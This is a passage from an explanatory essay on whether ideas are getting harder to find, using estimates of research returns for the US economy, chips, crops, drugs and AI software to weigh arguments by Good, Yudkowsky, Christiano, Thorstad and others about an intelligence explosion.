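| US economy, since the 1930s | About 23-fold | TFP growth fell by over two-fifths | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Steady, with density doubling every two years | 0.2 | 5 |
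| Major US crops, 1969–2009 | 6-fold to 24-fold | Steady, with yields rising 1.5% a year | about 3 to 5 | 0.2–0.3 |

The figures for crop research and yields come from an article in the magazine Asterisk. The approximate values of r are the growth rate of yields divided by the growth rate of research.

Each doubling of chip density needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before, even though research productivity in chips fell 18-fold. The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites that fall as evidence that good ideas run out, but density doubled about 21 times in those years while research effort doubled just over four times. In the whole economy, by contrast, keeping TFP growth constant while TFP doubles would take almost nine times (2^3.1) as many researchers.

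Medicine is harder to summarise because its research has several kinds of output. Bloom and his co-authors compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of published clinical trials. For cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight per trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. This ratio had risen in the decade before 1985. Patients can also benefit from a trial long after its publication, and death rates also depend on smoking and screening.

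Thorstad gives a longer record for drugs. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Part of this fall came from regulation rather than a shortage of ideas. From 1962, American law required companies to prove that a new drug worked, which made trials larger and more expensive.

The blog Nintil notes that Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the United States and reached a similar result.

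### Percentages or amounts?

All these results use constant percentage growth as the benchmark. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the paper, questioned that choice. If β is 3.1, a 41-fold fall in research productivity implies that TFP rose about 3.3-fold, so a 1% gain at the end added 3.3 times as many points to TFP as a 1% gain at the start. Measured in points gained per researcher, research productivity in the whole economy fell about 12-fold instead of 41-fold, which is still a large decline.

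For chips, the choice reverses the result. Transistor density rose about three million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold, so the number of transistors each researcher added to a chip of a given size rose more than 100,000-fold. Whether that counts as better research depends on what people do with the extra transistors, which the density figures don't measure.

The AI researcher François Chollet took a more pessimistic view in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), arguing that discoveries become exponentially harder as a field matures. In the notation used here, his idea amounts to:

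dA/dt = c × R × e^(−k × A)

The constant k measures how quickly difficulty rises. If research input grows at a rate n, technology eventually gains a constant amount, n ÷ k, each year. Exponentially growing research input then produces linear progress, the path Philippon found for American TFP.

Chollet supported the argument with a simulation. He gave a new field 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random difficulty. Researchers arrived one after another, and each chose the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they could make with a fixed amount of effort. On average, the first researcher scored 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

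Chollet's simulation was certain to show a decline, because he assumed a finite pool of discoveries and let researchers see in advance which ones were the best value. The early scores drop by 61% and then by 21%, so they don't follow a steady exponential. Chollet accepted that new fields create new discoveries, but he assumed the supply of new fields shrinks in the same way. The simulation therefore shows how exponential effort could produce linear progress, but it gives no evidence about how quickly difficulty rises in real research.

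### How many researchers, and how good?

The early figures for research effort are probably too low. R&D statistics cover company laboratories better than they cover independent inventors or engineers who improved machines on the factory floor, and these people did a larger share of the inventing in the 1930s than they did later. If actual research effort in the 1930s was twice the recorded amount, it has since risen 11- or 12-fold instead of 23-fold.

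American figures also leave out foreign research, although American firms use foreign ideas. The estimate of r would be too high if relevant research abroad grew faster than American research, and too low if it grew more slowly.

Allowing for duplicated effort barely changes r for the American economy, which falls from 0.32 to 0.31 when λ is 0.75 instead of 1. With the lower λ, a 23-fold rise in researchers amounts to only about a 10-fold rise in useful effort, so discoveries need not have become as much harder to make. But extra researchers also add less useful effort, and the two effects nearly cancel.

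The average quality of researchers may also have changed. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that, as research employs a larger share of the workforce, it draws in people with less talent for it. Measured productivity then falls even if discoveries are no harder to make, but it stops falling once that share stops rising. Adjusting for pay removes this effect only if less able researchers earn correspondingly less.

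Lower researcher quality alone could hardly explain the whole decline. Even if every researcher added since the 1930s had been only a fifth as productive as the original ones, useful effort would still have risen more than fivefold, and research productivity would have fallen by a factor of nearly ten.

In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones found more direct evidence that invention was getting harder. Inventors were making their first invention later in life and working in larger teams, which fits the idea that people have more to learn before they can add to a field. Cheaper communication could also have led to larger teams, but it would not explain why inventors start later.

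### Are ideas harder to find, or growth?

The most serious challenge to Bloom and his co-authors is that they combined two separate steps. Research produces ideas, and businesses turn them into output. In an example from Asterisk, if seed companies develop better varieties that farmers don't buy, yields stagnate even though the research has succeeded.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) used patents to measure the two steps separately. It matches American patents to nearly all private employers outside farming for 1977–2021. In these data, real R&D spending roughly tripled while the growth of sales per worker stayed fairly flat, the same pattern Bloom and his co-authors had found.

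On average, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D did not fall. Asterisk estimates that they have risen by about 50% since 1977, though the ratio varies too much to be sure of the rise. It also reports that breakthrough patents per dollar tripled. Earlier economists reported a decline partly because they studied companies listed on the stock market. Patents per dollar did fall at those companies, but they account for a shrinking share of all patents.

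Fort and her co-authors also estimated that in the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% tended to get about 2.6% more patents. By 2016 the increase was 4.8%. This comparison is more convincing than the simple ratio because it follows the same firms over time and removes the effect of changes that affect all firms equally, such as a more lenient patent office.

The response of a firm's patents to its own spending also differs from what Bloom and his co-authors mean by ideas getting harder to find. It is closer to λ than to φ. If accumulated knowledge makes discovery harder for everyone, the effect appears in the average number of patents that firms obtain in each five-year period, after adjusting for their research spending. Fort and colleagues estimated 18 versions of these averages and found a clear long-term decline in only two. But the legal changes of the 1980s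 made patenting easier, which would raise these averages and could hide a real decline.

The evidence from breakthrough patents has a similar weakness. The breakthrough score favours fields with a lot of new vocabulary, so part of the rise in these patents may reflect the growth of computing. Manufacturing's share of them fell from 73% to 12%, while firms in information, management and professional services came to account for about two-thirds.

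The second step, from ideas to output, appears to work well within individual firms. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker, and the link was strongest in the later years. But the part of that growth common to all firms, regardless of their patents, was relatively low after 2002. Fort and her co-authors suggest that firms may be learning less from one another's ideas.

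A steady link within firms does not prove that each patent still adds as much to the whole economy, because a firm can grow by taking customers from a rival. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) quotes research that supports this concern. In American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, each firm's R&D raised its own productivity more than before, but competition between technologies intensified and research became obsolete faster. If R&D raises a firm's productivity by 4% and rivals cancel three points of that gain, the return on the research is high, but the firm ends up only 1% ahead.

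The 2020 paper already partly answers Fort and her co-authors, because its claim is about "ideas, and the exponential growth they imply". By that definition, an idea's value is the percentage it adds to productivity. The number of patents per researcher can therefore stay constant while ideas get harder to find, if the average patent adds a smaller percentage.

Poor commercialisation is also a weak explanation for the results on chips. Transistor density is a technical property that does not depend on how many customers a manufacturer wins, yet keeping it rising at the same rate took 18 times as many effective researchers. Poor commercialisation is a stronger explanation for the TFP results, because TFP depends on how well businesses adopt inventions.

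The disagreement matters for predicting what more research could achieve. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that adding AI researchers would be enough to restore fast growth if research were the only constraint, but not if something else is holding growth back. Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, works at this think tank.

### Why growth slowed after 1970

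The equation allows three explanations involving research. Research input may have grown more slowly, discoveries may have become harder to make, or businesses may have become worse at turning discoveries into output.

Research input did grow more slowly. According to the National Science Foundation, American R&D spending rose from about 1.4% of GDP in 1953 to 2.8% in 1964, then fell to about 2.1% in 1978. After inflation, spending grew roughly 9% or 10% a year from 1953 to 1964 and less than 2% a year from 1964 to 1978. The timing fits a slowdown that began in the early 1970s, since research takes several years to affect productivity.

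The size of the effect is less convincing. With β at 3.1 and TFP growing 1.89% a year, as in Gordon's figures for 1920–1970, research input has to grow 5.9% a year to keep TFP growth from slowing. If research input grew only 1.8% a year, TFP growth would fall to about 1.4% after ten years. That fall is less than half as large as the one in Gordon's figures, which put TFP growth at 0.57% for 1970–1994.

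The same equation implies that the research boom of 1953–1964 should have raised TFP growth from about 1.9% to 2.5%, but productivity growth did not speed up that much. One possible reason is that much of the boom was government-funded work on weapons and spacecraft, which did little for productivity elsewhere. But if so, the later cuts to those programmes should also have done little harm to productivity.

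Slower growth in research input explains the low average TFP growth after 1970 better than it explains the sudden drop. Fort and colleagues report that R&D spending tripled, which amounts to roughly 3% growth a year. With r at 0.32, that would support steady TFP growth of about 1% a year, which matches Nordhaus's figure for 1970–2014. The match is only weak confirmation, because Bloom and his co-authors estimated β partly from the same decades.

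The evidence that discoveries became harder is broader and comes from chips, crops, drugs and the careers of inventors. Most of it starts around 1970 or later, so it cannot show whether difficulty began to rise faster then. The drug figures cover both periods, but research productivity was already falling steeply in the first. In a 1984 study, Jerry Hausman and co-authors found that patents responded less and less to research spending between 1968 and 1974. This may be a sign of a change, but they had data on only 128 firms.

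If difficulty rises at a steady rate, growth slows gradually. Growth drops suddenly only if many technologies reach their limits at about the same time. Airliner speeds reached their limit around 1970, but whether most other technologies did too cannot be determined from the cost records.

The third explanation has strong evidence, but mostly from later decades. Average productivity depends on each firm's market share as well as on what the firm knows. If one firm is twice as productive as another and its share of their combined workforce rises from 50% to 60%, their average productivity rises by about 7% without any invention. According to Asterisk, Ryan Decker and co-authors found that individual firms' productivity kept growing at its old rate while less productive firms gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attributed nearly all of the wider decline in competition to lagging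 firms catching up with leaders less often.

These findings fit the slowdown after 2004 much better than the one around 1973. Fort and her colleagues' data begin four years after the earlier slowdown started, and the weak growth common to all firms appears mainly after 2002. For the early 1970s, the best evidence that businesses became worse at using technology points to factors outside research, namely the oil shock and new environmental rules. Either could cut productivity within a year or two, while a shortage of researchers or good ideas would usually take longer.

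## Why an intelligence explosion would not need an accelerating past

The slowdown after 1970, whatever its cause, is evidence against forecasts that simply extend an accelerating trend. It has much less bearing on an intelligence explosion, because the argument for one is based on what a machine could do once it can design machines, and assumes nothing about how fast technology grew in earlier decades.

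### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the case in a few sentences, which amount to four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
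4. If people build one, its designs will lead to still better designers, and machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind.

Someone who thinks technology has barely advanced since 1970 could accept every step of Good's argument. The fourth step is the weakest, because machines could keep designing better machines while the gains shrank each time. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and much of the later dispute is about whether it would. His steps include no dates. In the same paper, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but that doesn't undermine the argument, which only concerns what would follow once such a machine existed.

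In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon explicitly decline to assume that Moore's law will continue, that technological trends are exponential rather than S-shaped, or that AI progress will speed up rather than slow down. They rely more on the advantages software has over brains. Developers can copy a program, run it on faster hardware and edit its code.

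Yudkowsky goes further and combines the forecast with a gloomy view of the recent past. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he cites an estimate that American TFP growth fell from 0.75% a year before the 1970s to 0.25% afterwards. Both figures are well below Gordon's, though the proportional fall is similar. He also suspects that in many fields, exponentially growing investment in science produces roughly constant progress each year.

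If that happened because discoveries were getting harder, it would count against Yudkowsky's forecast, since AI researchers would face the same difficulty. He mostly blames social factors that dilute the average researcher's contribution as a field grows. A group of AI systems might avoid that problem, but he offers no measurement that separates the two causes.

### When gains lead to further gains

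Yudkowsky's main contribution is to replace Good's fourth step with his condition on k, the size of each round of improvements relative to the one before. If the first improvement is worth d, the next round is worth k × d, the one after that k² × d, and so on. The total depends heavily on k:

| k | Total gain after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5d | 4.9d | Never exceeds 5d |
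| 1 | 10d | 20d | Grows by d each round |
| 1.2 | 26d | 187d | Grows faster each round, until something lowers k |

Yudkowsky calls the outcome with k below 1 a "fizzle". In his illustration, engineers build an AI as able as John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made, so millions of copies achieve little more than one would. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy. He uses "explosion" only for a k well above 1 with short rounds.

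The length of a round matters as much as k, as his example of the first nuclear reactor shows. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite in which each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. The reaction doubled every two minutes, so it grew about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before they shut it down. Doubling took that long only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without those neutrons, k would have been below 1. With the same k and no delays, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can improve its own software in a day could go through many rounds before one that needs a new chip factory finishes its first.

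The value of k also depends on how we measure an improvement. A k of 1 gives linear progress if we measure improvements in points, but exponential progress if we measure them in percentages. Because there is no agreed unit of intelligence, k is useful for stating the question clearly but hard to estimate. The returns to research, r, are easier to work with because they come from quantities that economists can at least try to measure.

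### Two histories with the same growth

The research equation shows how little we can learn from a growth record alone. Consider two hypothetical histories of the same country, with λ set to 1 so that researchers never duplicate one another's work. Discoveries get harder slowly in the "gentle" history and quickly in the "steep" one, but in the steep history the country also expands its research much faster.

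| | Gentle history | Steep history |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.2 | −1 |
| r, which is 1 ÷ (1 − φ) | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Growth of research input | 4% a year, then 2% | 10% a year, then 5% |
| Steady growth of technology | 5% a year, then 2.5% | 5% a year, then 2.5% |

An economist who saw only the growth of technology would have great trouble telling the histories apart. They would differ slightly during the slowdown, because growth takes time to settle at its new rate. Ten years after research growth halves, technology would be growing about 4.2% a year in the gentle history and 3.6% in the steep one, but TFP data are too noisy to show such a gap reliably.

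Now suppose that AI takes over research, and that research input rises in proportion to technology. Replacing R with A in the equation gives:

growth rate of technology = c × A ÷ A^(1 − φ) = c × A^φ

Each doubling of technology raises its growth rate by about 15% in the gentle history and halves it in the steep one. The table shows what happens if AI also multiplies research input tenfold at the start, which lifts growth from 2.5% to 25% a year. Growth rates in the table are logarithmic.

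| Years after AI takes over | Gentle: level of technology | Gentle: growth rate | Steep: level of technology | Steep: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 31% | 2 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 32 | 50% | 3.5 | 7.1% |
| 15 | 1,024 | 100% | 4.75 | 5.3% |
| 20 | Infinite | Infinite | 6 | 4.2% |

No real technology becomes infinite, so the last row only marks where the equation must fail. The results also depend heavily on the tenfold jump. Without it, growth in the gentle history would take a century to climb back to 5%, and the curve would reach infinity after 200 years. Growth accelerates when r is above 1, but the acceleration can be slow.

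The slowdown therefore leaves the question open, because both histories share it. They differ in how fast research input grows. Dividing the steady growth rate of technology by that of research input gives an r of 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25, in the gentle history and 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5, in the steep one. The figures in Bloom et al. imply an r of about 0.32 for the American economy and 5 for computer chips, on opposite sides of the threshold. An intelligence explosion depends on r for AI research itself, which could differ from both.

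Past acceleration would not imply a future explosion either. If research input in the steep history had grown 4% a year and then 10%, technology's growth rate would have risen from 2% to 5% a year. But r would still be 0.5, so AI would not cause an explosion.

### Why trend lines might break

Even if an intelligence explosion is possible, we may not be able to predict its date from a chart. Yudkowsky told Horgan that extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI makes no sense because such an AI "breaks your graphs". He added that we have no graph of progress towards AI capable of strong self-improvement, so nobody can know whether it is near or far away.

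Yudkowsky once put this point to Kurzweil in person. Kurzweil had a chart showing a $1,000 computer matching one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all at the usual pace of Moore's law. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same once minds with a billion times as much computing power could design chips. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence was what would keep Moore's law going.

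Yudkowsky thinks this puts cause and effect the wrong way round. Chips improve because engineers solve problems, so engineers who think faster should produce a faster Moore's law. If researchers run on the computers they design, a naive calculation has computer speeds doubling after 18 months, then after another 9, then after another 4.5, and reaching infinity after three years. He doesn't believe those numbers, but he thinks progress would speed up.

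The estimate for chips gives a similar answer. If r is 5 and density doubles every two years, a research input that rose in proportion to density would make density infinite in about 3.6 years. This calculation is still naive, because chip research needs laboratories and factories that don't speed up just because the chips do.

Yudkowsky overreaches when he reverses the argument and claims that if problems got hard fast enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could not have achieved exponential progress. The steep history is a counterexample, since its technology grows exponentially because research input does, yet AI causes no explosion. His claim fits chips better, because their density rose far faster than the effort put into improving them.

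He takes from the economist Robert Lucas the general lesson that a trend can hold for decades and still fail when the behaviour behind it changes. In the 1960s, American inflation tended to be higher when unemployment was low, so it seemed that the central bank could raise employment by accepting more inflation. When it tried, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the relationship broke down.

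Hanson prefers what psychologists call the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases instead of a detailed story about this one. He uses earlier jumps in economic growth. Yudkowsky objects that everyone chooses a different set of cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and one online critic chose past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which has been right. But Yudkowsky concedes that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data. His own model predicts a direction but not a speed, which avoids false precision but makes the model hard to test.

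The disagreement over extending curves is one of the conflicts Yudkowsky found among the strong claims of the three singularity schools. Under the strong Event Horizon claim, nobody can predict what smarter minds will do, which would rule out both sides' forecasts. The standard example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves only an equally strong player could foresee. But a much weaker player could still predict that Deep Blue would win, so some forecasts about superior minds may be possible. Good held a modest version of the Event Horizon view. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess what principles its successors would devise.

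### Would the change be gradual?

Christiano agrees that AI could speed up growth enormously, but he expects takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, to be gradual. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, roughly five times the recent rate, so people would notice the acceleration well before the fastest changes.

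His main reason is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one and put it to work. Many developers compete to find improvements, so few large and easy ones should be left for the first self-improving system to discover. In the research equation, suppose AI's contribution equals 10% of human research effort one year, then 20%, 40%, 80% and 160%. Total effort rises by 9%, 17%, 29% and 44% in successive years, so it accelerates without a sudden break, even if r is above 1.

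Christiano's continuous trends therefore differ from Kurzweil's. Christiano expects measured progress to accelerate gradually from its current pace, so current trends would remain informative for longer than Yudkowsky thinks. He doesn't expect Moore's law to keep its old pace after AI takes over research.

Yudkowsky answers with the example of the nuclear pile. Fermi's team pulled out a control rod six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then settled. After a final pull of twelve inches, it kept climbing, because the gradual withdrawal of the rod had moved k, the neutron multiplication factor, past 1. Fermi had predicted this because he understood the physics, but someone extrapolating from the earlier levels would have expected the reaction to settle again.

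Yudkowsky's other example is human evolution. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but people get far more than four times as much use out of their intelligence. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so large improvements in that ability were still easy to find. AI companies constantly test their systems for useful abilities, so they should leave fewer easy improvements undiscovered.

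This is a good reply, but it works less well for abilities that are useful only when complete. An AI that can do nine-tenths of a research project but needs a person for the rest may add little until it can do the whole project, and then add a great deal. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky also argued that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI out of most of the economy until very late. If so, there might be little warning in world output even if the technology improved smoothly.

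### Harder discoveries and lasting returns

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to put them several orders of magnitude ahead of us. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to increase a thousandfold. Some advocates expect much faster growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

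Thorstad's central objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He argues that the cause is the problems rather than the people working on them, so AI researchers would face it too. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

But research input also compounds. In the gentle history, research productivity falls by 43% each time technology doubles. By the time technology has improved a thousandfold, research productivity has fallen about 250-fold, but research input has risen a thousandfold, so growth is four times as fast as at the start. Thorstad notes that some models of explosive growth, including Roodman's, allow for declining research productivity. His objection succeeds only if r is below 1. The estimates for crops and the American economy support him, but the estimate for chips, another of his examples,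 does not.

Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks why high returns should last. The philosopher David Chalmers defended a version of the claim that k is at least 1, in which an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He pointed out that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, a computer versus nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Turing was also a far better designer than many people who were just as intelligent, so the example doesn't show that intelligence made the difference.

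Yudkowsky looks further back, to human evolution. Mutations that bring very little benefit rarely spread through a whole population, so the steady evolution of human intelligence suggests that worthwhile improvements to the brain did not run out along the way. He also sees no reason why such improvements should run out at our level, since humans may be the least intelligent creatures that can build a computer.

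This is some evidence that better minds are possible, but weaker evidence that self-improvement would accelerate. Natural selection did not become more effective as brains improved, so human evolution did not include the feedback loop. Measured values of r are also limited evidence, because they come from a few decades of human research and may not hold over a thousandfold improvement.

Thorstad also argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that advocates have not supplied it. This is a strong objection to anyone who is confident of an explosion, but it helps less in estimating how likely one is, because people disagree about what counts as extraordinary. It might seem just as extraordinary for progress to continue at human speed after machines had taken over research.

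### Exponential inputs and linear results

Thorstad's remaining evidence concerns computer performance. He cites work by Neil Thompson and co-authors showing that exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

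The computer scientist Ed Felten had made the same argument about chess on the CITP Blog. Ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the programs' efficiency grew exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, he wrote, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. Felten thought this very plausible but accepted that nobody could be sure.

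Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential depends on the unit. A player rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time, and each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly in points, but its odds against any fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither unit measures how good a program would be at designing its successor.

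Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same record. He told Horgan that if human ability were a natural ceiling for machines built by humans, returns should have diminished once chess programs passed the human level, and they did not. His observation is compatible with Felten's, because progress continued past the human level without a break but took exponentially growing inputs throughout. By Yudkowsky's figures, much of the progress came from software. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700, while a later program was rated about 3,200 with a fifth of the computing power.

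A better reply to Thorstad and Felten is that an AI can do more research without becoming more intelligent. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, a company can run ten times as many copies of a system for the same money. Research input then rises in proportion to computing power, even if performance on any single task hardly changes. The copies would probably duplicate some of one another's work, which would lower λ and therefore r.

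This reply defends an explosion in research more than the explosion in intelligence that Thorstad argues against. It would not fully satisfy Yudkowsky either, because he thinks faster or better-designed minds matter much more than additional ones. His reason is that no number of chimpanzees could do a human scientist's work.

### Growth faster than exponential

In an earlier CITP Blog post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten argued that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. He added that a quantity growing that fast still need not reach infinity. If its growth rate is 1% one year, 2% the next and 3% the year after, the rate can keep rising forever while the quantity stays finite at every date.

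Aghion, Jones and Jones draw the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, between what they call Type I and Type II explosions. In Type I, growth rates rise without limit but output is always finite. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Felten's case against a literal singularity applies only to Type II. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires neither type, only a period of very fast growth that ends far above the human level.

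In a comment on Felten's post, Christiano said that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1% and then 1%. He agreed that resources and the possibilities of technology would eventually run out, but he cared about whether growth could first reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would call a singularity. His figures show that growth rates can rise a great deal. But they fit a few large jumps as well as they fit a smooth acceleration, and world output has not accelerated since 1960.

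Thorstad thinks physical limits will slow progress sooner. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, dense circuits are hard to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are serious constraints on computer hardware, but human brains are far from the limits of physics. Yudkowsky notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. A mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

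Physical limits are therefore better evidence of where an explosion would end than of whether it could begin. The cost of energy and factories could still make it slow, especially if software improvements soon ran out. Fast thinking would also help less in fields where researchers have to wait for experiments.

### Weak links

The most developed economic objection is that research consists of many tasks, and the slowest ones hold back the rest. In Thorstad's example, if engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm as much as they like but leave the other tenth alone, the whole can run at most ten times faster.

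Aghion and colleagues build this idea into the research equation. In their model, machines do some research tasks and people do the others. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. When σ is below 1, the scarcest work sets the limit. If machines can do unlimited amounts of their tasks, and all the researchers move to the tasks that remain, the model implies:

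maximum rise in research output = (1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

| Share of tasks left to people | Maximum rise with σ = 0.5 | Maximum rise with σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 18-fold |
| 1% | 10,000-fold | 316-fold |
| None | No limit | No limit |

As long as people still have to do some tasks, research output can't keep accelerating on its own. A one-time advance in automation raises the level of technology but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. The rise could still be very large. In the steep history, a 100-fold increase in research input would eventually raise technology to ten times the level it would otherwise have reached. At a steady 1% a year, a tenfold gain takes about 230 years.

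Automation that continues year after year raises the growth rate. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, the effect is the same as adding four percentage points to the annual growth of research input. In the steep history, that would add two percentage points to technology's growth rate, with no further acceleration.

Once machines do every research task, however, the model produces a Type II explosion if φ is above zero, which is the same as an r above 1 when λ is 1. If σ is exactly 1, so that tasks replace one another more easily, an explosion is possible even while people still do half the tasks in both research and production, provided discoveries get harder slowly enough. The economist Phil Trammell found a mistake in the original proof of this result and supplied a correct one.

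The table also supports Yudkowsky's side of his dispute with Christiano. Cutting the share of tasks left to people from 10% to 1% allows a much larger rise than the earlier cut from 50% to 10%, and the limit disappears when people have no tasks left. Steady progress in automation could therefore have modest effects for a long time, then very large ones as the last tasks are automated.

Even complete automation might not be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Aghion and colleagues note that some essential processes are hard to improve however clever the designer is. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but the laws of thermodynamics limit the efficiency of power stations. The economists also give two reasons why new ideas get harder to find. Researchers have more to learn, which AI may handle better than people, and others have already made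 the easier discoveries, which AI can't change.

They also consider the case where innovation requires a human step after the machine's work. If new products replaced one another almost immediately, companies would earn little from that human step, and innovation could slow. This outcome depends on people remaining necessary, so it is a special case of the weak-link problem.

The record since 1970 supports the weak-link objection more than any other. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that we each have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people did in the 1970s, but we are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but somebody still has to decide which one. The paper still sees faster growth from AI as a distinct possibility once machines can do the great majority of these weak-link tasks. Jones and Tonetti fitted a similar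 model to historical data and found that automation makes growth accelerate, but remarkably slowly.

In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, Bayesian Investor accepts much of the structure of Jones's model but disputes his forecast. Jones uses a σ of 0.2 and assumes that machines take over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year, as they have for a century. Bayesian Investor argues that the low σ accounts for most of the slow growth and stops mattering once the weak links are gone.

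The disagreement is mostly about how general AI will be. Past machines each took over a few tasks, and people moved to the remaining ones. A system that could learn almost any research task might take over many at once, in which case the past century of gradual automation would be a poor guide. But if AI remains unreliable at tasks such as choosing research questions or running experiments, the old pattern could continue for decades.

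Weak links in the whole economy also need not be weak links in AI research, much of which takes place on computers. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which the ability to do mental tasks explodes while physical tasks hold back output. Machines could then become far more intelligent than people while buildings, power stations and farms improved much more slowly. Measured productivity growth might rise only modestly for some time.

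## Whether AI is now speeding up research and economic growth

If AI did all AI research, whether that research kept speeding up would depend largely on r, the returns to research in that field. No company has fully automated AI research, so nobody can measure r under those conditions yet. The available estimates come from software that people improved.

### Returns to research in software

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, takes its best data from Stockfish, a free chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how many rating points each update adds. Epoch AI converts these points into computing power, so an update counts as a doubling of efficiency if it strengthens the program as much as doubling its computing time would. The paper measures research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The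 resulting estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.5 and 1.1.

Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. For these fields it had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the researchers publishing papers. It used that single rate to narrow a wide initial range of possible values for r. The median estimate was above 1 in all four fields, but every range still included values below 1. The vision data measure the cost of training a system, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a system needs. Neither measures the cost of running a system, which determines how many AI researchers a company can afford to run.

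Epoch AI's estimate for the whole American economy was about 0.25, so returns in software seem unusually high. Davidson and Houlden (2025) later tried to include kinds of AI progress besides efficiency and estimated r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If AI did all the research and never duplicated its own work, each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate of efficiency by about 12% if r is 1.2 and by 65% if r is 3.6, but would cut it by 65% if r is 0.4.

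### When computing power is scarce

AI research depends on both labour and chips for experiments, and both have been growing. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, a comment on an online forum, estimates that AI algorithms become three to four times as efficient each year, while research labour grows 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. If the growth in labour caused all of the efficiency gains, r (the number of times efficiency doubles when research labour doubles) is about 2.7, but if the growth in hardware caused them all, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve very little.

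Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, split the credit. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight in research and labour one-third, and use logarithmic growth rates of 1.3 a year for computing power, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of combined research input | 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 | 1.15 |
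| r when both inputs grow | 1.1 ÷ 1.15 | 0.96 |
| r when only labour grows | 0.96 ÷ 3 | 0.32 |

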